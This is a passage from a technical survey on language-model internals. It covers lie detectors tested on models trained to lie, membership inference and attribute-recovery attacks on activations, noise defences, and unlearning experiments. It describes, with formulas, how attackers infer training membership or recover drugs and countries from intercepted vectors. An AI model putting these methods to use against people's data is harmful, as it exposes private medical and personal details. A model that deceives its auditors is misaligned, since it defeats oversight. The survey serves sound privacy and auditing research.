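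They tested two activation probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the tested model's answers, and a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, for which chance is 0.5. When prompts told 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of the two probes and the probability classifier fell to 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the corresponding original models. The follow-up probe kept the most signal.

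Only the judge that read the reasoning still performed well, scoring 0.82. Cooney and colleagues note that this is partly because they had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. If a model reasoned silently, the judge would not have this evidence.

The gender models' belief about the user's gender affects their French translations, so they clearly use it. Yet detectors that read the activations struggled to distinguish the models' false denials from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age or hair colour. Recognising that a particular reply contradicts the belief is harder than establishing that the belief is present.

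Cooney and colleagues describe a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes, and the weak hope is that they could be one auditing tool among several. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak one still plausible. An auditor who only wanted a list of replies worth checking could tolerate a probe that also fired on role-play, since anyone who read the flagged reply about Lind's health would see that it was a line in a comedy.

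## Privacy attacks: membership inference and intercepted activations

The access that helps an auditor find information a model withholds could also help an attacker learn about a person. An attacker might want to know whether the medical record of Anna Reyes, the patient in the clinic example, was in a model's training data, how much information about her the model contains, or whether she has diabetes. Each question requires a different attack, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

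Attribute enrichment is relevant mainly to how much the model knows about Anna and what her attributes are, because both could depend on what the early layers load at her name. Membership, meaning whether her record was in the training data, concerns one particular text. A model can load dozens of facts about a senator without having seen a given article about that senator, and it may have seen Anna's record once and retained nothing to load. Membership is still the standard test of whether a model leaks its training data, and some recent attacks use the hidden states to detect it.

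### Guessing what was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who has a text and some access to a model guesses whether the text was in the model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a model was trained on records from a diabetes clinic, anyone who learns that Anna's record was among them also learns that she was probably a patient there.

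Most attacks give the text $x$ a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the text's $T$ tokens:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Training makes members more probable, so they tend to score higher. Other text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice, also tends to score higher. The Zlib attack corrects for this by comparing the score with how much a compression program can shrink the text. Another attack, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. These attacks need the model's probabilities but not its hidden states.

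Researchers usually report the AUC (the AUROC of the lie-detector studies), here the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Many also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members an attack catches when its threshold wrongly flags only, say, 1% of non-members. An average can hide a serious leak. If an attack ranked 5% of members above every non-member and scored everything else at random, its AUC would be

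$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525,$$

which looks like failure, although the attacker could identify those 5% with confidence.

As with a lie detector's flags, how far to trust an accusation also depends on how common the real cases are. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, and the attack has true-positive rate $T_p$ and false-positive rate $F_p$, the share of its accusations that are right is

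$$\frac{\pi T_p}{\pi T_p + (1-\pi)F_p}.$$

If an attack catches 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and half the texts in the test set are members, 83% of the texts it flags are members. Among 10,000 medical records, of which 1 in 100 is a member, the same attack would catch 5 of the 100 members and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 5 of the 104 flagged records, or about 5%, would be members. That is still about five times better than picking records at random, and a flag might add something to what an attacker already suspected, but on its own it would be weak evidence that Anna was a patient.

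### Test sets that gave the answer away

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published membership inference attacks on language models with AUCs of up to about 0.8. The researchers rarely had random samples of texts that a model had trained on (members) and texts that it hadn't (non-members), so they assembled the two sets afterwards. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023, so an attack can do well by detecting how old a text is.

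Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much such differences matter. They built simple classifiers that use only the text, without querying a model. These classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. At a false-positive rate of 5% on WikiMIA, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members, while a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. Checking only whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 onwards identified 52.3%.

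Narrowing the gap in dates did not eliminate the differences in wording. In one test set, scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February 2023 to contain "GPT-4", which came out in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a piece of formatting code for a conference with a March deadline. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested six sets assembled after the fact and found strong differences between members and non-members in all of them.

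In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text already split into training and test portions. Their benchmark, MIMIR, takes members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, and attacks on it barely beat guessing.

However, Meeus and colleagues warned that MIMIR's own filtering could make members and non-members distinguishable. To ensure that non-members were new to the model, MIMIR's creators removed test texts that overlapped too much with the training data. They could not filter the members in the same way, so stock phrases may be more common among members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that a word-count classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of MIMIR.

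### Results on cleaner tests

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of a model's training data. The developers of the Pythia models shuffled the data and saved copies of each model during training. For a copy saved partway through the first pass, texts the model has already been trained on are members and texts still to come are non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups don't differ systematically. Text-only classifiers could not distinguish them, and neither could six published attacks. Across five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013.

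A much more expensive attack does better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of their own to see how each text affects a model that has read it. For a text $x$, they compare the loss $f(x)$ of the model under attack with the losses of models that trained on $x$ and of models that did not:

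$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(f(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(f(x))}.$$

Comparing the two groups accounts for easy texts, such as legal notices, which get a low loss from both. With 128 of these reference models, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on every text once. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size.

Training on the same data repeatedly increases the risk. A model trained twice on half of a dataset was easier to attack (AUC 0.744) than one trained once on the whole dataset (0.620). A clinic that fine-tuned a small model on its patients' records for several passes would therefore expose those patients more than a developer that trained a model on each record once among billions of other texts.

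A membership inference attack can succeed without revealing what a text contains. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked most likely to be members were in the training data. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to write the next 50. For the member easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those tokens. The attack was also tested on a pool in which half the texts were members. If only 1 in 100 were, about 2.4% of the texts with equally high scores would be members.

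The most recent benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers much larger models. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and public training data. Members and non-members were matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-count classifier scored 0.50 on average, so the matching seems to have worked. The best attacks, including Zlib, one of the simplest, averaged 0.68. Zlib scored 0.59 on text from the main phase of training and 0.78 on the smaller, more selective collection used next. The higher score came largely from curated maths problems, which were much easier to detect than other text.

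Zlib's 0.59 on OLMo is still higher than its 0.50 on Pythia. The OLMo models are mostly larger, but Shi and colleagues also kept only non-members that shared little wording with the training data, which tends to make detection easier. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the gap between their best result and chance.

### Looking for membership inside the model

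All these attacks use a model's outputs, so they could miss evidence in its hidden states. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) presents memTrace, an attack that examines those states. As a model processes a text, memTrace records how confident the model's predictions are at each layer, how concentrated its attention is, and how much the hidden states change from one layer to the next. For Pythia-1B, this gives 2,085 measurements per text. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns from labelled examples to tell members from non-members. *AttenMIA* (2026) also uses attention to infer membership.

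Makhija and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85 across their test sets for their attack, memTrace. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, memTrace scored 0.89 for Pythia-1B, while the output-based attacks scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Features from the middle layers worked best. If the result reflects membership, an attacker can learn far more from hidden states than Hayes and colleagues could from outputs using 128 reference models.

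However, the earlier criticisms also apply to memTrace's test sets. It uses WikiMIA and BookMIA, a set of book excerpts on which Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.914 from the text alone. Its other main results come from MIMIR, and Makhija and colleagues give no text-only baseline for any of these sets. Because memTrace is trained on labelled examples, it could learn any difference between the two groups of texts, even one unrelated to whether the model was trained on them.

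One of the models they tested works as an accidental control. MIMIR's labels record whether a text was in the training or the test portion of the Pile. Pythia and GPT-Neo trained on the Pile, so for them the labels mark membership. LLaMA-7B trained on other public collections. Those may contain many of the same articles, but they would have no obvious reason to include the Pile's training portion and leave out its test portion. If memTrace detected membership, it should do much worse on LLaMA, but it does about as well:

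| MIMIR texts | Pythia-6.9B (trained on the Pile) | GPT-Neo-2.7B (trained on the Pile) | LLaMA-7B (trained on other collections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The most likely explanation is that memTrace mostly detects differences between the texts, which any capable model would process differently. There is some evidence against this, because MIA-Tuner, an attack that also learns from labelled examples, scored about 0.50 on the same Wikipedia texts. Any differences are therefore not easy for every method to find. Running memTrace on Wang and colleagues' shuffled split would settle the question. Shi and colleagues did not test memTrace because their benchmark covers only attackers who see nothing but outputs.

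Even if memTrace's result were genuine, it would have little to do with enrichment. MIMIR also includes versions of its texts with about 15% of the words changed but the meaning kept. Makhija and colleagues ran memTrace on these, and it recognised only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia members for Pythia-1B. Changing a few words would leave intact most of the facts that a model loads about a person, so memTrace evidently doesn't rely on those facts.

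Exact wording may be the wrong thing to test for when the concern is privacy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased record can preserve sensitive information without matching the original, while a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one in it. If the model was trained on a newspaper article that reported Anna's diagnosis, it could have learned the diagnosis even though her medical record was not in the training data.

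### How much does a model know about someone?

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, estimate how much a model knows about an entity from the vector at its name. They give the model the sentence "This document describes [entity]", which Shrivastava and Holtzman later used in their study of refused facts, and average the subject representation over three layers about three-quarters of the way up. From this average $z$, a probe predicts the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly:

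$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot z}},$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights it learns. They used 3,472 entities, including politicians, films and football clubs, with about five questions on each.

Across six models, the probe's predictions for entities it had not seen correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. In a second test, which measured the accuracy of the models' biographies of people, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.77. Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of an entity's fame, had a correlation of at most 0.32 with accuracy on the questions. The name's vector therefore contains a good deal of information about how accurately the model can answer questions about that entity. At a correlation of 0.64, though, the typical error is still 77% of what it would be if the probe predicted the average for every entity.

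The probe might partly be detecting what kind of thing a name refers to. Models tended to be more accurate than average on entities whose vectors pointed towards words like "Senator" or "Players", so a probe could do fairly well by giving politicians and sports teams high scores. To test whether the probe also responds to newly learned facts, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single entity, and repeated this for 20 entities. On average, the model's accuracy on the entity rose by 0.16 and the probe's score rose by 0.18. The name was the same before and after fine-tuning, so its wording cannot explain the rise in the probe's score.

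Fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for those entities hardly changed. For 85 of them, the model's average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24. When the researchers copied the vectors at these names from an intermediate layer to just before the last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned to within about 0.01 of its original level. The vectors still contained the facts, but the later layers had stopped the model from stating them. The result may not be typical, because the researchers chose these 85 entities for the disagreement between the probe and the model's answers. Still, anyone who tries to delete personal facts from a model's weights needs to check whether the intermediate vectors still contain them.

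The probe measures coverage, meaning how much the model learned about an entity from all its training data together, so it can't establish whether a particular record was in that data. If a model was trained on 500 articles about a senator, adding or removing one would barely change the vector at her name. Anna's record might have been in the training data once and left her score as low as that of someone who never appeared there. The probe also uses only a name, so if Anna shares hers with a well-known novelist, her score will reflect the novelist's fame.

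Coverage and membership are most nearly equivalent for a private person who appears in a single source. A clinic could test this by choosing half of its patients at random, fine-tuning a model on their records, and running the probe on every patient's name. Because the selection was random, the two groups of names would not differ systematically. If the scores separated them anyway, someone running the probe would need only a patient's name to tell whether the clinic had used that patient's records.

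Learning how much a model knows about a person, or whether text about them was in its training data, does not reveal a specific attribute such as a diagnosis. Gottesman and Geva note that their probe can estimate how accurately a model will write about Napoleon but not whether it knows which military academy he attended. An attacker who wants a particular attribute has to look for it specifically. The probes that recover facts a model refuses to state did worse on individuals than on countries and occupations.

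### Attributes in intercepted vectors

Attackers have had more success with attributes that appear in the prompt. Distributed inference extends split inference by dividing the layers among several machines, most of which never receive the user's text. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs one of these machines, follows the protocol, and tries to identify a sensitive word from the vectors passing through it.

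The attacker starts with a list of candidates, such as ten drugs, and obtains the model's vectors for each at the same layer. Raw vectors are hard to compare, because in some layers a few large directions dominate them all and make every word look alike. The attack finds and removes these directions. It also has to cope with long words, since a tokenizer may split "Amoxicillin" into "Am", "oxic" and "illin". It therefore averages the vectors for a candidate's tokens to get $\bar{c}_q$, averages each run of the same length in the prompt to get $\bar{h}_k$, and scores the candidate by its closest match:

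$$S_q = \max_k \cos(\bar{h}_k, \bar{c}_q).$$

The highest-scoring candidate is the attacker's guess. The method needs no labelled examples from other patients.

Lyu and colleagues tested two GPT models with 12 and 36 layers and a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. They used prescription records, where the secret was the drug, and airline reviews, where it was the reviewer's country. These are the percentages of correct guesses among ten candidates, so chance is 10%:

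| Model | Layer | Drug | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 2 | 82.1 | 89.9 |
| | 6 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| | 10 | 93.7 | 53.5 |
| GPT-large | 6 | 66.3 | 98.0 |
| | 18 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| | 30 | 99.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| | 18 | 64.2 | 23.2 |
| | 30 | 99.0 | 82.8 |

On a third dataset, of human rights judgments, the attack identified the relevant legal article 45% to 99% of the time. Without the step that removes the dominant directions, accuracy on drugs and countries fell to between 10% and 15%. The drug and country tests make the attack easier, because each record belongs to one of the ten candidates and the attacker knows the list. A server handling ordinary prompts would also have to detect when a prompt matched none of its candidates.

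All of this can be explained without enrichment. Lyu and colleagues define an attribute as sensitive information in the input itself, so the vectors encode the drug because the record names it. Drugs were easiest to identify in the deepest layers tested, which might mean that the model had added information that helps distinguish them. But in both GPT models, countries became harder to identify with depth.

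A small change to the experiment would test enrichment. The records would name only drugs, and the candidates would be the conditions that doctors prescribe them for. If the attack matched type 2 diabetes to a record that mentioned metformin, the link would have come from the model's weights.

### What enrichment could add to the stolen text

A server that can recover the whole prompt has little need for that link. Lyu and colleagues report that two attacks from 2025, one by Luo and colleagues and one by Qu and colleagues, reconstruct users' prompts from the hidden states passed between machines.

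The easiest case is a device that converts tokens into their starting vectors and leaves every layer to the server. Li, Li and Yang (2026), in *HiddenEcho*, describe the standard attack, in which the server compares each vector $e$ it receives with the starting vector $E(v)$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\min_{v}\,\|E(v) - e\|.$$

If the device sends the vectors unaltered, each one exactly matches its nearest token embedding, so the server can read the prompt. No enrichment has happened yet because no layer has run.

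If the device does run some layers first, the vectors it sends may already contain associations loaded from the weights. But for a fixed model they are still a function of the text, $h_\ell = f_\ell(x)$. For any attribute $A$ of the patient, it follows that

$$I(A; h_\ell) \le I(A; x),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An attacker who has both the prompt and the model can compute $h_\ell$ for themselves, so intercepting it gives them nothing new. Someone who recovers the word "metformin" can simply look up what it treats. Enrichment may make the diagnosis easier to read, especially for an attacker who intercepts only a few of the vectors, but it cannot add information about Anna that the text and the model lacked.

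If the server doesn't have the early layers, this argument doesn't show that Anna Reyes's privacy is protected. Suppose the clinic has fine-tuned a model on its patients' records and runs the early layers on its own computers, while an outside company runs the rest. The brother's message asks only to move her appointment. If the early layers add her diagnosis to the vector at "Reyes", the clinic will send it to the company even though the prompt doesn't mention it. Recovering the prompt would not reveal the diagnosis, but reading the vector might. Enrichment itself would cause this leak, and neither Lyu and colleagues' attack nor prompt recovery tests for it.

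### The cost of adding noise

As a defence, the device can add random noise to its vectors before sending them. Li and colleagues found that the error this causes grows as the vectors pass through the server's layers, so noise strong enough to hide the words can also ruin the model's answers. Their system, HiddenEcho, is designed to correct this error. The server sends some of its hidden states back, and a smaller network on the device combines them with the original, noise-free vectors to produce the answer.

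They tested this with Qwen2-1.5B on several classification tasks, including one on financial text and one on BBC news. Their privacy score measures resistance to the attack that looks for the nearest token, and 1 is best. The last two columns give the AUC on the task itself, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Task | Noise | Privacy score | Noise alone | With HiddenEcho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial text | Strong | 0.988 | 0.596 | 0.875 |
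| Financial text | Weak | 0.886 | 0.617 | 0.889 |
| BBC news | Strong | 0.973 | 0.648 | 0.685 |
| BBC news | Weak | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.960 |

With noise alone, the model could barely do the financial task. HiddenEcho recovered much of the lost performance on that task, but helped only a little on BBC news with strong noise. It also requires the user's device to run the extra network and receive more data from the server. In the version shown here, the server returns the hidden states from all its layers. A lighter version returns only the most useful ones and usually performs slightly worse.

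Lyu and colleagues tested a different noise-based defence, DP-Forward, against their own attack on GPT-large. As they increased the noise, the attack's success rate fell towards that of guessing, but the model also became much worse at classifying the prescription records. None of the settings they tried stopped the attack while keeping the model useful.

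## Removal experiments: does it help to delete the fact where it is loaded?

If a model's early layers load a fact it should withhold, one remedy is to stop them from loading it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds particular information, and researchers can choose which weights to change. Trying this remedy also tests whether leaks begin with enrichment. If they do, deleting a fact from the layers that load it should leave less to recover than blocking the later steps that extract it or put it into words.

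Part of this prediction follows from the architecture. For a given text, the vector at a name after any layer depends only on the weights up to that layer, so an edit to layer 20 can't change what a probe reads at layer 10. In the toy example, the vector at "Lind" was $(2, -1, 3)$, where the 3 stood for his asthma. Retraining the head that copies the illness number would keep "asthma" out of the text but leave the 3 in the vector. Changing the two MLPs that produce the 3 by adding 1 and 2 would give $(2, -1, 0)$.

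Experiments still have to show whether deleting a fact in an early layer works in a real model, where many layers contribute to a fact. They also have to show whether the deletion protects against people who see only the model's text, or who retrain the model.

### Editing the lookup layers

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares these two kinds of deletion in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using two sets of facts. The first set gives the sports of 1,567 athletes (basketball, baseball or American football). The second contains only facts from CounterFact to which the model assigned a probability above 50%.

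To find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, they trained a probe on each layer and chose the MLPs where probe accuracy rose fastest. These were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 of the other models. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such a probe, so for that dataset they first identified the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLPs that supply those components.

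They compared edits to these lookup MLPs with edits to components identified by causal tracing and attribution patching, two methods for finding the components that most affect the final answer. Both methods often identified later layers, although causal tracing also identified some of the lookup layers. Other comparisons used edits to random components, all the MLPs or the whole model.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. They fine-tuned only the chosen weights, using the loss

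$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{false sport}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other athletes}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ordinary text}}.$$

The edits all worked about equally well on the prompt used in training, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". On a multiple-choice version of the same question, only the lookup edits still worked to any useful extent. Models with those edits chose the false sport more often than models with any other edit, by over 40 percentage points.

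Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Learning one athlete's sport should not reveal another's, so any recovery suggests that the old facts had survived. Up to 63% of the deleted information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. However, in the full results, editing random components, all the MLPs or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit than that the lookup layers are a uniquely good place.

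On CounterFact, relearning recovered no more than 7% after any edit, so the test was too weak to separate the methods.

Probes gave similar results. After edits chosen by the output-based methods, a probe could still read the true sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The architecture guarantees much of this, because edits to later layers leave earlier vectors unchanged. After the lookup edits, the true sport was much harder to read in early layers. This result is more informative because fine-tuning rewarded only the model's answers, so the early layers could have kept the true sport and added a signal that later layers turned into the false one. In Gemma-2-9B, though, editing all the MLPs, random MLPs or the whole model made the true sport about as hard to read.

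In another experiment, the researchers lowered the probability of "basketball" for every basketball player, without teaching the model a replacement. These are the percentages of correct answers afterwards:

| Weights changed | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
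| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching gives the clearest example of hiding a fact without removing it. The edited model never named basketball on the original prompt, but chose it 77% of the time from a list of four options. Random guessing would pick it about 25% of the time. After the lookup edit, the model chose it only 11% of the time, so it seems to avoid the right answer, which also leaks information about the fact. Editing all the MLPs left the model closest to not knowing the fact. General knowledge scores differed by less than two points across these edits.

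### Does the location matter?

Later studies differ on how much it helps to edit the right weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, controlled where a model stored its facts. They used TOFU, a standard unlearning test with 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They trained two models on the 90% of the questions that the models were meant to retain. Then they trained the models on the other 10% while changing only a random tenth of the MLPs' value vectors, which an MLP combines to produce its output.

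They could then unlearn those facts either in the weights that held them or in a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods and both models, they found no significant difference in the trade-off between forgetting and retention. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the trade-off score was 0.619 when they targeted the weights that held the facts and 0.625 when they targeted the other tenth.

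This result seriously challenges the idea that a developer has to find where a fact is stored. But both sets of weights were scattered throughout the model, so the experiment doesn't compare early layers with late ones. Lee and colleagues also judged success by the models' outputs and didn't test whether retraining would bring the facts back.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's personal details in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then measured how accurately each unlearning method's changes targeted those weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. A method given the location of the details reached 0.915.

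The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each of 100 people whose details they had unlearned. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than SimNPO on numerical details. It also used a different training objective, so location may not explain all of its advantage on email addresses.

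The two studies are compatible if location has little effect on a model's answers right after unlearning but a larger effect on what later training can recover. Neither study tests the enrichment stage, because Boglioni and colleagues also chose their weights at random across most of the network.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) supports precise editing but does not show which layers are best to edit. Its method edits the parameters that encode a concept. After relearning, a Gemma model edited this way answered 51.5% of questions about the concept correctly, compared with 85.4% for the next most effective method.

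In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) also erased the concept from the tokens' starting vectors, before the first layer. This limited accuracy after relearning to 35% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. The original enrichment study, which Geva led, found few of an entity's attributes in those starting vectors, but even a little information there may help a model relearn. The edit may also make the concept's own words harder for the model to recognise, which would hinder relearning regardless of what the layers contained.

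The type of model may matter too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating by Old Maps* that fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B shifted the attention components that mattered for a task much more than it shifted the MLPs. They argue that methods which locate components before updating them seem effective largely because researchers apply them to factual knowledge, where MLPs dominate. This favours Guo and colleagues' approach for facts in those models, but is less encouraging for Qwen models, in which Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a larger role.

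### Removed or only hidden?

Editing early layers is not enough to delete a fact if the edit is designed only to change the output. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, showed this with two popular editing methods, which they used to rewrite MLPs in layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J's 28. The edited model stopped giving the deleted answer, but the logit lens often showed that answer rising in the intermediate layers' predictions and disappearing before the final layer. With 20 guesses per fact taken from these intermediate layers, the researchers recovered up to 38% of the facts deleted by one of the methods. Some of those could be lucky guesses, since a list of 20 likely languages, for example, will often include a person's mother tongue.

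Training the edit to also scramble the logit lens's readings reduced this to 2.4%. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the activations, still recovered 28%.

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in model weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made adversarial attacks less effective.

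Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain mathematically how a model can pass every test of its output and still hold the information. Suppose the unembedding matrix turns a direction $v$ into the same score for every token, so that $W_U v = \lambda \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Moving the final vector $h$ any distance $s$ along that direction then has no effect on the probabilities:

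$$\text{softmax}(W_U(h + sv)) = \text{softmax}(W_U h + s\lambda\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(W_U h).$$

The number $s$ could encode a diagnosis without leaving any trace in the text or the probabilities at that step.

To look for such information, they trained a new output matrix for each layer on 80% of the questions a model was supposed to have forgotten, and tested it on the rest. Across three benchmarks, these matrices generally recovered more information than the model's own output contained. For example, three unlearned models gave the year of Elton John's stag party as 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the new matrices at layer 28 all produced the right answer, 2005.

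One weakness of the TOFU evidence is that its 400 forgotten questions concern only 20 authors. If the researchers split the questions at random, the new matrix's training set would have included about 16 of each author's 20 questions, and the matrix may have learned about the authors from those. Running the same procedure on a model that had never encountered the authors would show how much this matters. The matrices also use activations from when the model is answering, so the results can't show whether a fact was loaded at the name or retrieved after the question.

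Reisizadeh and colleagues went on to train models so that these matrices could recover less. On news articles, they then retrained the unlearned models for 75 steps and scored how much of the original text each could reproduce. Their model scored 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. For knowledge of the articles' content, the gap was smaller, at 45.3 against 50.1. (The paper's text gives these improvements as 61% and 19%, but the scores imply about 35% and 10%.)

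All the methods substantially lowered the model's score on news it was meant to remember, from 55.2 to 41.7 with the new method and to between 40.3 and 42.6 with the others.

### What else goes with the fact

Enrichment also supplies the facts for legitimate answers, so deleting one attribute may damage others, especially if related facts share directions in the activations, as Chughtai and colleagues suspected. Patil and colleagues measured the effect on neighbouring facts, which have the same relation and answer but a different subject. Deleting a single fact from GPT-J with one of the editing methods changed accuracy on its neighbours by about 4 to 10 points, and accuracy on random facts by a point or less. More aggressive edits made the fact harder to recover by rephrasing the question, but they changed accuracy on neighbours by about 28 points.

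Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this happens because facts share structure inside a model. They trained six small models on Wikipedia in ways that made biology more or less separate from other subjects, then made each model forget biology. Under two of three unlearning methods, the models with the most separate biology lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated model, for the same amount of forgetting. The advantage was much smaller under the third method, and the training could also have changed other properties of the models. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, lost more performance than distant ones.

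A deletion can also be too narrow. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that a list of facts to delete may miss others the model has memorised. The list might include the title of an author's book but not its year of publication. The paper's remedy is to prompt the model for more attributes of the items already on the list.

If a clinic had fine-tuned a model on Anna Reyes's record, deleting "diabetes" would achieve little while the model still associated her with metformin. Deleting the medication too might affect the model's information about other patients who take metformin. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) introduces a test of this problem in which a model that processes images and text must forget one attribute of a person, such as their school, and remember everything else about them.

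### Keeping the fact from being loaded

Unlearning does nothing for an in-context secret, because the weights contain nothing to delete. It is also hard to verify even for stored facts. The alternatives try to ensure that the model never has the information when it shouldn't use it:

| Measure | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Stored facts identified before training | Facts in the prompt, or that the model can infer | Training a new model, and losing some harmless text |
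| Confining knowledge to removable weights | Stored facts in subjects labelled during training | The same | A special training procedure |
| Adding a secret to the prompt only for entitled users | In-context secrets | Stored facts | The assistant can't use the secret for anyone else |

Filtering the training data has the strongest evidence of withstanding retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

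The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's activations on harmful topics helped prevent this. No tested defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt.

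To filter out personal data, the developer would have to know what to remove before training. If someone asks for deletion afterwards, the developer would have to retrain the model or find another remedy. A filtered model could still infer Anna's diagnosis from a prescription in the prompt.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) keeps the sensitive text in training but confines what the model learns from it. Wybitul and colleagues describe a version in which biology articles update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. The procedure switches those parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The developer can then delete them.

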